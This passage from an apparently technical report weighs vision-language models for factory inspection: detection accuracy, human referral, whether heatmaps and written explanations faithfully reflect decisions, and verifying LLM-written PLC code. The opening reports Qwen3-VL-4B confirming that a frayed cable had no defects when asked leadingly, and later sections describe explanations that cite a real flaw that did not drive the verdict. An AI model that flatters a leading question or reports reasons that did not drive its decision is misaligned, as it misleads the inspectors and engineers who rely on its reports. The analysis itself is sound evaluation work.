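
In the most worrying example, Qwen3-VL-4B gave contradictory answers about the same picture of a cable with damaged insulation. When the researchers asked neutrally whether the object had any defects, it described exposed, frayed copper wires at the centre right. When they asked it to confirm that there were no major defects, it answered that there were none and that the insulation was intact.

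One example doesn't show how often this happens. The problem would matter less than it seems on an automatic station, because engineers write the question once and the model gets the same wording for every part. They would still have to measure the escape rate for that exact wording, and again after any change. An assistant that workers question in their own words is more exposed, because someone who wants to finish an order will naturally ask whether the part is fine.

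Arunan and colleagues conclude that even the best small models are not ready for real inspection, and the models' scores support this. They also acknowledge that no professional inspectors helped to design the questions. The test also shows a much higher share of defective objects than a production line would. It has five pictures for each condition of each object, so only about a quarter can show defect-free objects. Excessive false alarms would therefore hurt a model's results less on this test than on a line where 998 parts in 1,000 are good.

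### Letting a conventional detector decide

One remedy is to have a conventional detector make the decision and use a language model only to write the report. In Malikussaid and Gohar's system for wind-turbine blades, for example, a detector trained on blade pictures finds and classifies each flaw. A fixed program then converts the flaw's coordinates into words such as "top right", and the language model writes the report from this text. It is not given the picture.

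On 70 test pictures, the detector found 85% of the flaws in a group that excluded dirt, the easiest type to see. GPT-4V, working alone, found 22%, partly because it shrank each picture to about half its width before analysing it, so small flaws disappeared. The comparison favours the detector, since GPT-4V dates from 2023 and had no training on these flaws.

The evidence for the effect on the reports is more convincing because the researchers changed one thing at a time. When a language model received only the types of flaw, 58% of its sentences about location were wrong. Adding the coordinates reduced this to 14%. GPT-4V working alone had an overall hallucination rate of 65%. A small language model given the coordinates and fine-tuned on 947 sample reports had a rate of 18%, which fell to 4% when the software also supplied the relevant maintenance procedure.

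None of this improves the detector. Across all flaw types, it missed about one flaw in eight, and about one in five of its detections was false. The language model can't mention a flaw that the detector missed, and it will write a fluent report about a false detection. These error rates also don't show whether the report gives the real reason for a rejection.

The MMAD team tried the opposite arrangement, in which the language model decides with the detector's help. They drew PatchCore's findings on the pictures and showed them to InternVL2-40B, an open model that had judged 64% of parts correctly without them. Its accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the style of drawing. They explain that the detector marks something even on good parts, and the model mistook these marks for defects. When they instead told the model in words where the true defects were, its accuracy reached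 89%. Even then it misjudged about one part in nine, so a plant that combines the two should not let the language model overrule the detector.

### Comparing with a good part

Human inspectors often compare a doubtful part with a good one. A plant can easily give a model a good part for comparison too, because it has plenty of them and its camera always photographs them from the same angle. In RobustMAD, adding a good example raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on defects by 8 points. But it lowered the larger Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 2 points and the older InternVL2-4B's by 11.

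Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary vision-language models process each picture separately and compare the results only later, when a fine scratch may already have been lost. AD-Copilot has an extra component that compares the two pictures early and passes a summary of the differences to the language model. Without this component, the same training raised the underlying model's MMAD average from 72.2% to 80.5%. Adding the component raised it to 82.3%, so most of the improvement came from the training data.

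The choice of example also affects the score. AD-Copilot scored 83.4% when the developers picked the good picture most similar to the part, about one point more than with a random one. Providing a good example takes little effort and is worth trying, but a plant has to test it on the exact model it intends to use.

### Fine-tuning on inspection data

Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about 1,600 MMAD pictures, and its average score rose from 71% to 87%. They attribute part of this gain to a new method that trains the model to reconstruct the defective region internally before it answers. In their own comparison, however, the method made little difference for a model of this size. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 87.0%, against 87.1% with the method.

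Fine-tuning also seems to have improved the model's ability to name defects much more than its ability to detect them. AD-Copilot reports that, before fine-tuning, the same model named 56% of defect types correctly and correctly classified 71% of parts as good or defective. Anomaly-LR, the fine-tuned model, scores 83% and 75%.

Yeh and colleagues trained and tested on the same 38 kinds of product. This is a weakness in a test of general ability, but a plant would also train and test on its own parts. It might get better results with more pictures of each part, since the study's 1,600 pictures averaged only about 42 per product. Performance losses on unfamiliar products are a separate problem. A second model, which the researchers trained on a different collection, averaged 82% on six sets of pictures it had not trained on, ranging from 67% on metal parts to 95% on textured surfaces.

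### Second looks and referral to a person

A model could also check its own answers, but reasoning for longer does not by itself make it more accurate. In tests by AD-Copilot's developers, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly was right about whether a part was good or defective 69% of the time, compared with 56% for the version that reasons at length first.

Having the model look at the picture again works better. EVAD picks out suspicious regions, enlarges up to 16 more of them and lets the model revise its first answer. On the MVTec AD pictures it corrected 38 missed defects and 17 false alarms, but created 5 new misses and 9 new false alarms. On VisA it made the model slightly worse at telling good items from defective ones. *M3-AD* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer and penalises it for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. This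 training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 73% to 80% on pictures from the same public collections as the training data.

With abstention, the model leaves doubtful parts for a person to judge. How much this helps depends on whether the doubtful parts are the ones the model would get wrong. *M3-AD* finds that vision-language models often make confident mistakes about small flaws and complicated parts. Abstention does not catch such mistakes, because a model that classifies a frayed cable as intact with high confidence will not refer it to a person.

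A detector's score is a better basis for referral, because a plant can set the threshold from its own parts. It could run the detector on 999 good parts not used in training and take the tenth-highest score as the limit. A later good part then has about a 1% chance of exceeding that limit, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as conditions stay the same. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) points to a newer image dataset, MVTec AD 2, that shows how hard it is to keep thresholds valid when conditions change. The method also controls only false rejects, and controlling escapes in the same way would require calibrating on defective parts.

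In the simplest form of referral, a person re-examines every rejected part, which in the example means 518 parts instead of 10,000. If the inspector judges 95% of them correctly, about the level of the researchers in MMAD, false rejects fall from 499 to 25 and escapes rise from one to two. This assumes that the inspector stays alert even though more than 96% of the rejected parts are good. It also assumes that the flaws are no harder to see than usual, but some will be.

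A defective part that the model passes never reaches the inspector. To find such parts, someone has to check a sample of those that passed. If one part among 9,482 is defective, a sample of 500 would include it only about one time in nineteen.

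## Whether a model's explanation reflects its decision

An inspector who re-examines rejected parts works faster if each one comes with a reason. Engineers want the reason so they can find out whether the model responds to defects at all, but a reason that helps the inspector can mislead them on that question.

### Plausible, correct and faithful explanations

A vision-language model may write its explanation in a separate step from its verdict, so it can cite a real defect that played no part in the verdict. Suppose a model has learned to reject plastic housings with dark bands. It receives a photograph of a housing with a scratch at the upper left and the shadow of a loose cable along the right-hand edge, and rejects the housing because of the shadow. When the inspector asks for a reason, the model finds the scratch and cites that instead.

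The inspector sees the scratch and accepts the explanation. The explanation is plausible, because it convinces a person, and correct, because the scratch is there. It is not faithful, because the rejection did not depend on the scratch. The model will keep rejecting good housings until someone ties the cable back, and after that it may pass the next scratched one.

Other explanations of the same rejection would fail in other ways:

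| Explanation | Plausible? | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch at the upper left | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dark band along the right edge | Hardly, since a shadow is no reason to reject a part | Yes | Yes |
| Crack along the right edge | Until someone looks | No | Partly: the right place, but the wrong thing |

The explanation about the dark band is unconvincing, but it would lead an engineer to move the cable. Someone who has to repair the housing needs only a correct explanation. An explanation that is merely plausible is of little use, and it can do harm if it stops people from looking further.

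A model can be right for the wrong reason. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the pixels that anomaly detectors responded to with defects that people had marked, and found the effect in at least some cases for every model it studied. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that the effect can make industrial inspection models systematically miss a wide range of defects.

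Researchers use the word "faithfulness" in several senses. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adopts the usual definition, that a faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, measure faithfulness by how much a model's confidence changes when the highlighted pixels are removed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, use the word for whether an explanation's claims about the part are true, and their human raters saw the same scale labelled "correctness". A reader can tell which sense a paper means by checking what the researchers compared the explanation with, since comparing it with the part measures correctness.

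*Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses the word "explainable" loosely. It supports its method with multiple-choice accuracy on MMAD, which does not show why a model chose an answer. The method also represents the model's intermediate reasoning as lists of numbers instead of words, so an inspector can't read it.

### Heatmaps and the deletion test

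A heatmap colours each area of a picture by how much it is supposed to have mattered to the model's decision. Jia and colleagues tested three common ways of making heatmaps.

Grad-CAM uses the last stage of an image network, which represents the picture as many coarse grids of numbers, one for each pattern the network has learned to respond to. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the predicted class would rise if each value rose slightly, and uses the average as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the picture to make a heatmap. The heatmap cannot show finer detail than the grids, which were only two by two cells in one of the tested networks.

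Attention Rollout is for vision transformers, which divide a picture into small patches and pass information between them through a series of layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information each patch takes from every other. Rollout averages the weights within each layer and gives equal weight to the information that each patch carries forward unchanged. It then multiplies the results through all the layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the summary the network uses to make its decision.

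RISE treats the model as a black box. It hides random parts of the picture, records the model's confidence, and repeats this with thousands of masks. It then rates areas as important if they tend to be visible when confidence is high. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture, which is too slow for checking every part on a line but feasible for a sample.

A heatmap from any of these methods may look convincing and still highlight pixels that the model did not need. The deletion test checks for this:

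1. Rank all the pixels in the picture by their importance in the heatmap.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, for instance by setting them to zero.
3. Record the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted.
4. Remove the next group and repeat until nothing is left.

The deletion score is the model's average confidence as pixels are removed in the order the heatmap ranks them, most important first, so lower is better. Suppose a model starts out 90% confident. If its confidence falls to 10% after the first tenth of the pixels is removed and stays there, the score is 0.18. If it falls only after half the pixels are gone, the score is 0.50. Removing pixels in random order gives a baseline, and a heatmap that scores no better than this has not identified the pixels that matter to the model's decision.

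### An audit on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues ran this test on wafer maps in May 2026. A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips, and a wafer map marks which of them failed their electrical tests. The failures often form a pattern, such as a ring or a scratch, that points to a particular fault in production. The researchers had about 173,000 maps that people had sorted into eight patterns and a ninth class for no pattern. They trained four kinds of network on them, three times each, and tested each kind on 594 maps.

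In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the nine classes. Balanced accuracy and the first deletion score are averages over all three training runs, and the other scores come from one run per network.

| Network and its usual heatmap | Balanced accuracy (%) | Usual heatmap, pixels blanked | Random order, pixels blanked | RISE, pixels blanked | Usual heatmap, pixels blurred |
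|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 79.9 | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2 | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 90.1 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

For the two most accurate networks, using Grad-CAM to choose which pixels to remove worked about as well as choosing them at random. ResNet18's heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. This was hard to see when the heatmap was laid over the wafer, as is usual, because the wafer's own pattern showed through and made the blob seem to vary. An engineer looking at a few of these pictures could easily have concluded that the network was examining the defects.

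ViT-Tiny was the least accurate network, but it had the best heatmap when each network used its usual heatmap method. The ranking stayed the same on 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, which is evidence against the explanation that a weaker network relies on fewer pixels and so makes them easier to find. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, its score rose to 0.492, about the level of random removal. The choice of heatmap method therefore accounted for most of the difference in scores.

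RISE scored about 0.1 for every network. The accurate networks depended on particular pixels, and Grad-CAM had missed them. But RISE has an advantage in this comparison because it builds its heatmap by setting pixels to zero, and the test removes pixels in the same way.

The order changed when the researchers blurred the pixels instead of blanking them. ResNet18 became the best of the four, while ViT-Tiny fell from first place to a near tie with Swin-Tiny for last. On a wafer map, zero stands for the background outside the wafer, so blanking removes the evidence completely. Blurring mixes in the neighbouring values and may leave a compact cluster of failures recognisable, which worsens the score of a heatmap that correctly found the cluster. But blanking can produce wafers unlike any in the training data, and a network may lose confidence for that reason alone. Jia and colleagues conclude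 that a deletion score describes a combination of network, heatmap method and way of removing pixels, and that anyone who reports one should name all three.

### From small networks to foundation models

The four networks have between 5 and 28 million parameters. The inspection model AD-Copilot has 7 billion, about 250 times as many as the largest of them. The wafer scores therefore can't predict how a heatmap would perform on a vision-language model, and a second experiment suggests they would not hold even for similar networks trained differently.

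In that experiment, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the same four kinds of network, already trained on general photographs, to tell good from defective objects in MVTec AD. This is closer to how a plant would use a foundation model. Among the usual heatmaps, ResNet18 with Grad-CAM now had the best score, at 0.413, and ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout had the worst, at 0.770. RISE no longer had the best scores, which ranged from 0.656 to 0.938. One likely reason is that a part with pieces blanked out still looks defective, so the network's confidence in "defective" stays high whatever the test removes. They fine-tuned each network only once, so the exact order is uncertain.

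It also produced an example of an explanation that matched the defect better than it matched the model's decision. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps showed fairly well where the defects were, overlapping them more than any other network's heatmaps did. But they did worst in the deletion test because they ranked the pixels poorly by their effect on the decision. Inspection papers commonly check whether a heatmap covers the defect, but that check would not have revealed this problem.

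The method of checking explanations is easier to apply to foundation models than the scores are. RISE and the deletion test need only an image and the model's confidence in its answer, so a plant can use them on a foundation model of any size if the supplier provides that confidence. Grad-CAM and Attention Rollout need access to the network's internals, which providers normally don't give for models running in their data centres. Neither was designed for a model that answers in sentences, where the verdict, defect type and location may each depend on different pixels. The random-order baseline takes very little extra work and would have revealed the two useless heatmaps on the wafer maps.

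### Checking written explanations against known defects

Written explanations allow a different check because they contain claims that are true or false. AnomalyJev, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, extracts these claims and compares them with what is known about each picture.

A small language model with 0.8 billion parameters receives the explanation but not the picture. It answers a fixed set of questions by choosing from lists: whether the explanation reports a defect, which of the object's known defect types it names, and in which of nine regions of the picture, such as top left or top centre, it places the defect. A simple program then checks that a stated type matches the label in the dataset and that a stated region overlaps the area that people marked as defective.

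An explanation with the wrong verdict scores zero. One with the right verdict scores 1 for correctness if it contains no false detail, 0.5 with one false detail and 0.25 with two. A bare "yes, there is a defect" could therefore get full marks for correctness, so a second score measures completeness. On most defective parts, that score gives 0.5 for the right verdict and 0.25 each for the right type and the right place.

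Wang and colleagues applied AnomalyJev to 11,586 explanations from 11 models, five built for inspection and six for general use. Each model had to state whether the pictured object had a defect, what type it was and where. Two experts rated 440 of the explanations for correctness without knowing which model had written them, and they gave the same rating 92% of the time. One expert also rated explanations from another dataset, bringing the total to 640. AnomalyJev's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.94 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

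The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the experts helped write the paper and followed written instructions very similar to the tool's scoring rule. Much of the agreement also comes from the verdict, since a version that checked only the verdict still reached 0.87. The figures show that the tool scores explanations much as a person following the same rules would, but not that those rules capture everything an inspector cares about. For instance, the tool doesn't check how many defects an explanation reports.

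| | Specialised inspection models | General models | Chance of a gap this large if specialisation made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.503 | 0.439 | 37% |
| Completeness (0 to 1) | 0.543 | 0.514 | 42% |

The specialised models scored slightly higher on average, but neither difference is statistically significant. With only 11 models, the test could easily miss a real advantage, so the result does not prove the two groups are equal. Still, a plant shouldn't assume a model sold for inspection explains defects better. The highest completeness score went to a general model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. AnomalyGPT, a specialised model, came first for correctness largely because its set phrases contain few details that could be wrong.

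Both groups did poorly in absolute terms. A model would average about 0.5 if it always reached the right verdict and always added one false detail. Logical anomalies were harder to describe than surface damage. Completeness ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 on the dataset that includes logical anomalies, and from 0.50 to 0.75 on MVTec AD.

AnomalyJev measures whether a model's text correctly describes the defect, but it cannot measure what caused the decision because it never changes the picture to see whether the verdict changes. The housing model's report of a scratch at the upper left would get a full score even if the scratch had not caused its verdict.

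### Removing the stated reason and asking again

Counterfactual testing comes closer to identifying what caused a model's answer. If the model explains its answer by a feature in a picture, someone can edit that feature out and ask again. Researchers at Mercedes-Benz automated this in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025). After a vision-language model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer, a language model picks a feature named in the explanation and writes an instruction for an image editor. The editor changes that feature and should leave the rest of the picture alone. The vision-language model then answers the same question about the edited picture, and a language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the change.

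On 120 questions about everyday pictures, five models scored between 0.435 and 0.674, where 1 means both the answer and the explanation always fitted. The score depended heavily on which language model extracted the features and judged the results. With the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did this work and 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did.

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) published a larger version, *EDCT-Bench*, in September. They used 300 pictures with questions: 160 of everyday scenes, 80 of traffic and 60 about the positions and orientations of objects. They added a program that checks whether the editor changed the right area and left most of the background alone. They also made clear that an answer need not change after every edit. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still answer "car" when the headlights are gone,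 but it must stop citing the headlights.

Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60, and the other five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. Questions about spatial relations were the hardest for every model. The models generally updated their answers more reliably than their explanations. In one example, a model based its answer on a racket's strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

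Two people checked 100 of the judgments. They agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched their verdict in 83 of those, so the judging is fairly sound. When a model scores low, it may have relied on something other than the strings, or it may have failed to notice that they were gone. In the second case, its first explanation might still have been faithful. Ding and colleagues say that a pass shows only that these particular edits revealed no inconsistency, so a high score doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful either.

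*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* used a finer measure on eight open models and more than 5,000 pairs of pictures. An editor removed one object from each picture, and the researchers measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. They calculated how strongly the size of this shift correlated with whether the explanation mentioned the object. If explanations were faithful, they should mention an object more often when removing it caused a larger shift.

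The correlation was weak, averaging 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the models answered first and explained afterwards. When they reasoned step by step before answering, it fell to 0.20 and 0.13. All eight models showed this drop on both datasets. This is surprising, because reasoning written before the answer can at least influence it. The result is a modest reason for a plant to ask for the verdict first, which would also let the reject gate act sooner.

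The same work shows how much editing alone can shift a model's answer probabilities. As a control, the researchers ran 500 pictures through the editor with the instruction to change nothing. In the one model they tested this way, the probabilities still shifted by 0.035 on average when the model answered first, compared with 0.096 when the editor removed an object. When the model reasoned first, the shifts were 0.079 with no requested change and 0.138 with an object removed. Without such a control, researchers could mistake the effect of the editor's traces for the effect of the missing object.

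All these results come from everyday and traffic pictures, not pictures of factory parts. An inspection model might do better because its pictures are so uniform, or worse because a hairline scratch is easier to overlook than a racket's strings. A plant could run a cleaner test than the researchers could by photographing the scratched housing with and without the cable's shadow. Varying the shadow this way leaves no editing traces, and the plant would need the editor only to remove the scratch. If the verdict changes with the shadow but not with the scratch, the reported reason was not the real one. A few dozen parts might be enough to reveal a strong dependence on the shadow.

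Engineers can also make part of an explanation faithful by design. If Bosch's needle station printed the written rule that caused a rejection and the measurements that triggered it, the printout would faithfully explain the last step of the decision. It would not explain why the seat model had outlined a flaw there. If the model had outlined a shadow by mistake, the station would apply its rules to the shadow as if it were a flaw.

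### Explaining faults from sensor signals

Machine monitoring has the same problem, and most people also can't judge a table of pressures and flows by eye. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026) turns the signals into text before a language model makes the diagnosis. Li and Zhao tested the method on data from a rig at Cranfield University in England that pumps water, oil and air through pipes.

The software learns what normal operation looks like from 500 samples of sensor readings. It selects typical samples and tries to reproduce each new reading as a weighted mixture of them. If the mixture fits badly, something may be wrong, and the difference between the reading and the mixture shows which sensors deviate and by how much. For the sensors that deviate most or earliest, a language model describes in up to 100 words whether the value is rising or falling and whether it is above or below normal.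 The description leaves out possible causes.

In a second step, the language model makes a diagnosis from these descriptions, an account of the process and descriptions of known faults. It can also request data from other sensors. The software runs each case five times and takes the most frequent diagnosis.

Li and Zhao tested seven language models on 13 cases covering five types of fault. The best, DeepSeek-R1, diagnosed 10 correctly (77%), and the others between 3 and 8. With so few cases, the best model's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 46% to 95%. The method needs no examples of faulty signals, which is useful where faults are rare. However, the fault descriptions came from a publication about the same rig, so the models did not have to recognise a fault that nobody had described.

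An explanation can sound reasonable and be wrong. In one case, the water line was blocked, but Qwen2.5-7B diagnosed a blocked air line and wrote that the deviations in two pressure sensors matched this fault. A blocked air line would have raised the pressure at one of those sensors, but the pressure there had fallen. DeepSeek-R1 correctly diagnosed the blocked water line. It wrote that the water flow had dropped to zero although the valve was opening further, and it ruled out a blocked air line because the air flow had risen. An engineer can check each of these statements against the readings.

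Such a check again establishes only that the explanation is correct. Li and Zhao did not test whether their explanations were faithful, and the vote complicates the question because runs that agree on a fault may give different reasons for it. A test would be fairly easy with their design, because the diagnosis depends on text and tables that an engineer can read and edit. If the model cites falling flow as its reason for diagnosing a fault in the water line, the engineer can delete the description of that sensor, block requests for its data and run the diagnosis again. Deleting the description, unlike editing an image, leaves no traces elsewhere in the input. However, this would test only the second step. If the first language model described a falling pressure as stable, the diagnosis could follow faithfully from a false description.

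## Whether a line may rely on a model nobody can explain

Tests can show that a model has given a false reason for a decision, but nobody can yet say in general how a large model reaches its decisions. A plant that installs one may have to rely on something that neither its staff nor its supplier can explain. The argument that it should not do so has four premises:

1. Errors on a production line can injure people or send bad goods to customers.
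2. A plant may rely on a decision that can do such harm only if it has justified this beforehand.
3. To justify it, someone has to know how the model decides.
4. Nobody can know this about a large model.

If all four premises are true, a plant must not let a large model make any decision that could do this kind of harm. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

### The case for and against each premise

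Errors can injure people when a robot arm works beside them or a program controls a press. Many other jobs carry little risk. A bad schedule wastes time, and a crooked wrapper on a chocolate bar annoys a customer. So the argument is strong for some uses of a model and very weak for others, even within one plant.

The case for demanding justification before a plant relies on a model is that the alternative is to wait for accidents. A plant can use a new model without relying on it, for instance by running it beside the existing inspection station for a few months while the old station's results still determine which parts pass. Using the model may be how the plant learns most about it, and the trial's results become part of the justification.

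Most of the dispute is about whether justifying reliance on a model requires knowing how it decides. The best reason to think it does is that a good record covers only conditions that have already occurred. The model that rejected plastic housings with dark bands could have had a perfect record until a cable came loose and cast a shadow. An engineer who knew that the model responded to dark bands could have predicted the failure, which would have been impossible from the record alone.

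On the other hand, plants have always relied on human inspectors without knowing exactly how they judge a part. They test inspectors on sample parts and check some of their work. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people have long experience of how inspectors fail: they get tired or bored, and they miss small flaws more often than large ones. A model can fail in ways few people would think to test for, as when one mistook a blurred bottle for a lens. The same model installed on twenty lines may also make the same mistake on all of them, whereas twenty inspectors are unlikely to share a blind spot.

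Probably nobody can follow a large model's calculation through billions of parameters, but a plant rarely needs that much detail. An engineer can test whether a verdict depends on a shadow by photographing the same housing with and without the shadow. Such experiments reveal only the dependencies someone thought to test for. In a conventional control program, an engineer can trace any output back to the line of code that set it, even though hardly anyone reads a large program from beginning to end.

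### What operators, engineers and safety assessors need to know

Operators have to decide within seconds whether to act on a model's verdict. They need to know where the flaw is, how often the model is wrong about parts of this kind, and what to do if no answer arrives. They can look at the part themselves, so a correct explanation is enough even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict.

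A process engineer tracing a fault has more time but a harder question to answer. If a worn grinding wheel has increased rejects, correct descriptions of many flaws will help, since they may show that all the flaws lie on the same side. But if the model is responding to a shadow, those descriptions may lead the engineer to the wrong machine. The engineer doesn't know at first which is the cause, and so needs faithful explanations more than anyone else in the plant.

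A safety assessor has to judge whether a machine is safe enough before it runs. Explanations of single decisions help little, because the judgement has to cover every situation the machine could reasonably meet, including some that have never occurred. The assessor needs a limit on how often the machine can do harm, or on how much harm it can do, and evidence that the limit will hold. There are three ways to provide both without understanding the model: measure its failures, check its output, or restrict what it can do.

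### Replacing understanding with statistics

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a run with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This rule gives the 300 defective parts needed to show an escape rate below 1%.

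To show that a model fails less than once in a million trials, a plant needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once. The chocolate-bar line runs at 80 bars a minute, so it would take 26 days of non-stop running to produce three million bars. Measuring escapes, the defective parts that the model passes, takes much longer because only defective parts count as trials. If 0.2% of parts are defective, the plant would have to make 1.5 billion parts to get three million defective ones, which would take about 36 years at the same speed.

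Safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour. A common level for robot safety functions allows fewer than one per million hours. To show this by testing alone, a plant would have to run one machine for three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure. Running a hundred identical machines would shorten the test to about three and a half years.

Engineers certify conventional safety equipment to this level without waiting so long. They know the failure rates of its relays and sensors from many other machines, and how the parts are connected, so they can calculate how often the whole will fail. Nobody can yet calculate a large model's failure rate from its parts. This strongly supports the premise about understanding, at least where the harm is severe and has to be very rare.

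The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that nothing relevant changes. Pictures of consecutive parts from the same batch are so alike that a thousand of them may count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. If the lamp, the steel supplier or the version of the model changes, the plant has to start the count again. It might not notice a change of model version. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* that the names they used to access several commercial models identify a service and not a fixed version.

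For ordinary inspection, statistics can still be enough. A plant that can tolerate an escape rate of 1% can collect 300 defective parts and run them through the station. It can do this faster by keeping old rejects and putting them back on the line, but this tests only for kinds of defect that somebody has already caught.

### Checking a control program instead of the model that wrote it

A plant can also check a model's output without knowing how the model produced it. This works best when there is time to check and when checking is easier than producing. An inspection verdict is a poor candidate, because checking it means inspecting the part again. A PLC program is a much better one, because a language model writes it once, engineers can take days to check it, and the PLC then runs it without the model.

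The first check is the compiler, which covers grammar, names and data types. Chen and colleagues used CycleBench, a set of 301 programming tasks, to measure how much the compiler misses. They ran each generated program and a correct reference program on the same inputs and compared all the outputs after every scan (one pass through the PLC's cycle). Across eight language models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of those that compiled was wrong.

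One of the errors involved a shift register, a row of memory cells whose contents move one place at each pulse. A PLC could use one to record which of the last four parts on a belt are bad. GPT-4o wrote a version that updated the cells in the wrong order, so each new value was copied into all four cells at once. In the test, the register should have changed from 1111 to 0111, but it changed to 0000. If 1 meant a bad part, the PLC would have lost the record of three bad parts. The program compiled and ran, and after a reset two scans later its outputs were right again.

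Errors of this kind are easy to miss even when someone runs the program. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that compiled but behaved wrongly. Checking the outputs only after the last scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. The most common faults were in how the program updated its outputs (27%), in arithmetic or limits (22%), and in timing or the order of calls (16%).

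Formal verification can establish more than any number of test runs. A program called a model checker turns the control program into a mathematical model and searches every reachable state for one that breaks a stated property, such as "the press never closes while the door is open". If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every sequence of inputs that the mathematical model covers. This is true whether a person or a language model wrote the code, so in principle a plant can rely on the code without understanding the language model that wrote it.

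In practice the proofs are incomplete. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary KUKA. A language model writes the program, compiles it, runs it with test inputs and repairs it, and any edit cancels all earlier test results. On 117 tasks, each a single block of code, an average of 72.6% of the finished programs passed formal verification. AutoPLC, a method published in 2025, averaged 62.4% on the same tasks. A program passed if the model checker could prove at least 80% of its properties. Each task had about five properties, so a program could typically pass with one unproved, possibly the one about the press and the door.

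The model checker also could not prove or disprove any of the 174 properties of programs that used a standard timer. Machines use timers constantly, for example to wait until a clamp has closed. The missing results come from a limit of the study's tools and don't show that the programs were wrong, but an assessor can't count them as proofs.

A mistake in the requirements is worse, because a model checker can then correctly prove that a program meets the wrong requirements. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks, which came from earlier research, and found faulty properties in 43. After further review, the researchers had revised 53 tasks. These were short, published exercises, and a plant's own requirements for a new machine may well contain more mistakes.

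### Simulation, self-checks and human review

Simulation shows what the program does with particular inputs. Tu and colleagues ran generated programs inside 65 existing control projects. They had adapted these projects from the plant descriptions in *Spec2Control* (2025), a study of language models that build control logic. They compared sampled outputs with a reference program's under up to six scenarios, such as normal operation and readings beyond their limits. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100, and the best earlier method averaged 31.4.

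Simulation found errors that the compiler had missed. In a task from a refinery, the program had to send one setting to a controller when the flow was low and another when a sensor failed, with the sensor fault taking priority. The first version of SemaPLC's program compiled but used the same setting for both. When the test forced a low flow, the output was 2,500 instead of 500, and the language model corrected the program. Such a test can only find errors that occur in the scenarios chosen for it. The scoring also left out outputs whose names marked them as alarms or faults, which a safety assessor would want to see first.

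The table gives percentages, except in the last row, which gives a score from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 was the only model with top results in both studies, and newer models would probably do better.

| Test | Average of all models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CycleBench: compiles, one attempt | 84.9 | 96.7 |
| CycleBench: right outputs after every scan, one attempt | 74.6 | 84.4 |
| CycleBench: right outputs after every scan, chosen from five attempts | 83.3 | 86.7 |
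| SemaPLC: at least 80% of properties proved | 72.6 | 82.1 |
| SemaPLC: compiles inside an existing project | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| SemaPLC: agreement with the reference outputs in that project | 52.2 | 65.4 |

Better models write programs that almost always compile but don't always behave correctly. All of GPT-5.5's programs compiled inside the existing projects, yet their outputs often differed from the reference. Models also do worse on longer programs. In CycleBench, models asked directly got 87% of tasks right when the reference program had at most 20 lines, and 49% when it had more than 80. Programs for real machines are often far longer than 80 lines.

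The row with five attempts shows the gain from having a language model test its own work. Before writing any code, the model writes a set of tests in a separate session. It then writes five programs and tries once to repair any that don't compile, and the software picks the one that does best in the tests. This raised the average by almost nine points. Chen and colleagues warn that because the same model writes both the tests and the code, a misunderstanding of the task can appear in both and go unnoticed.

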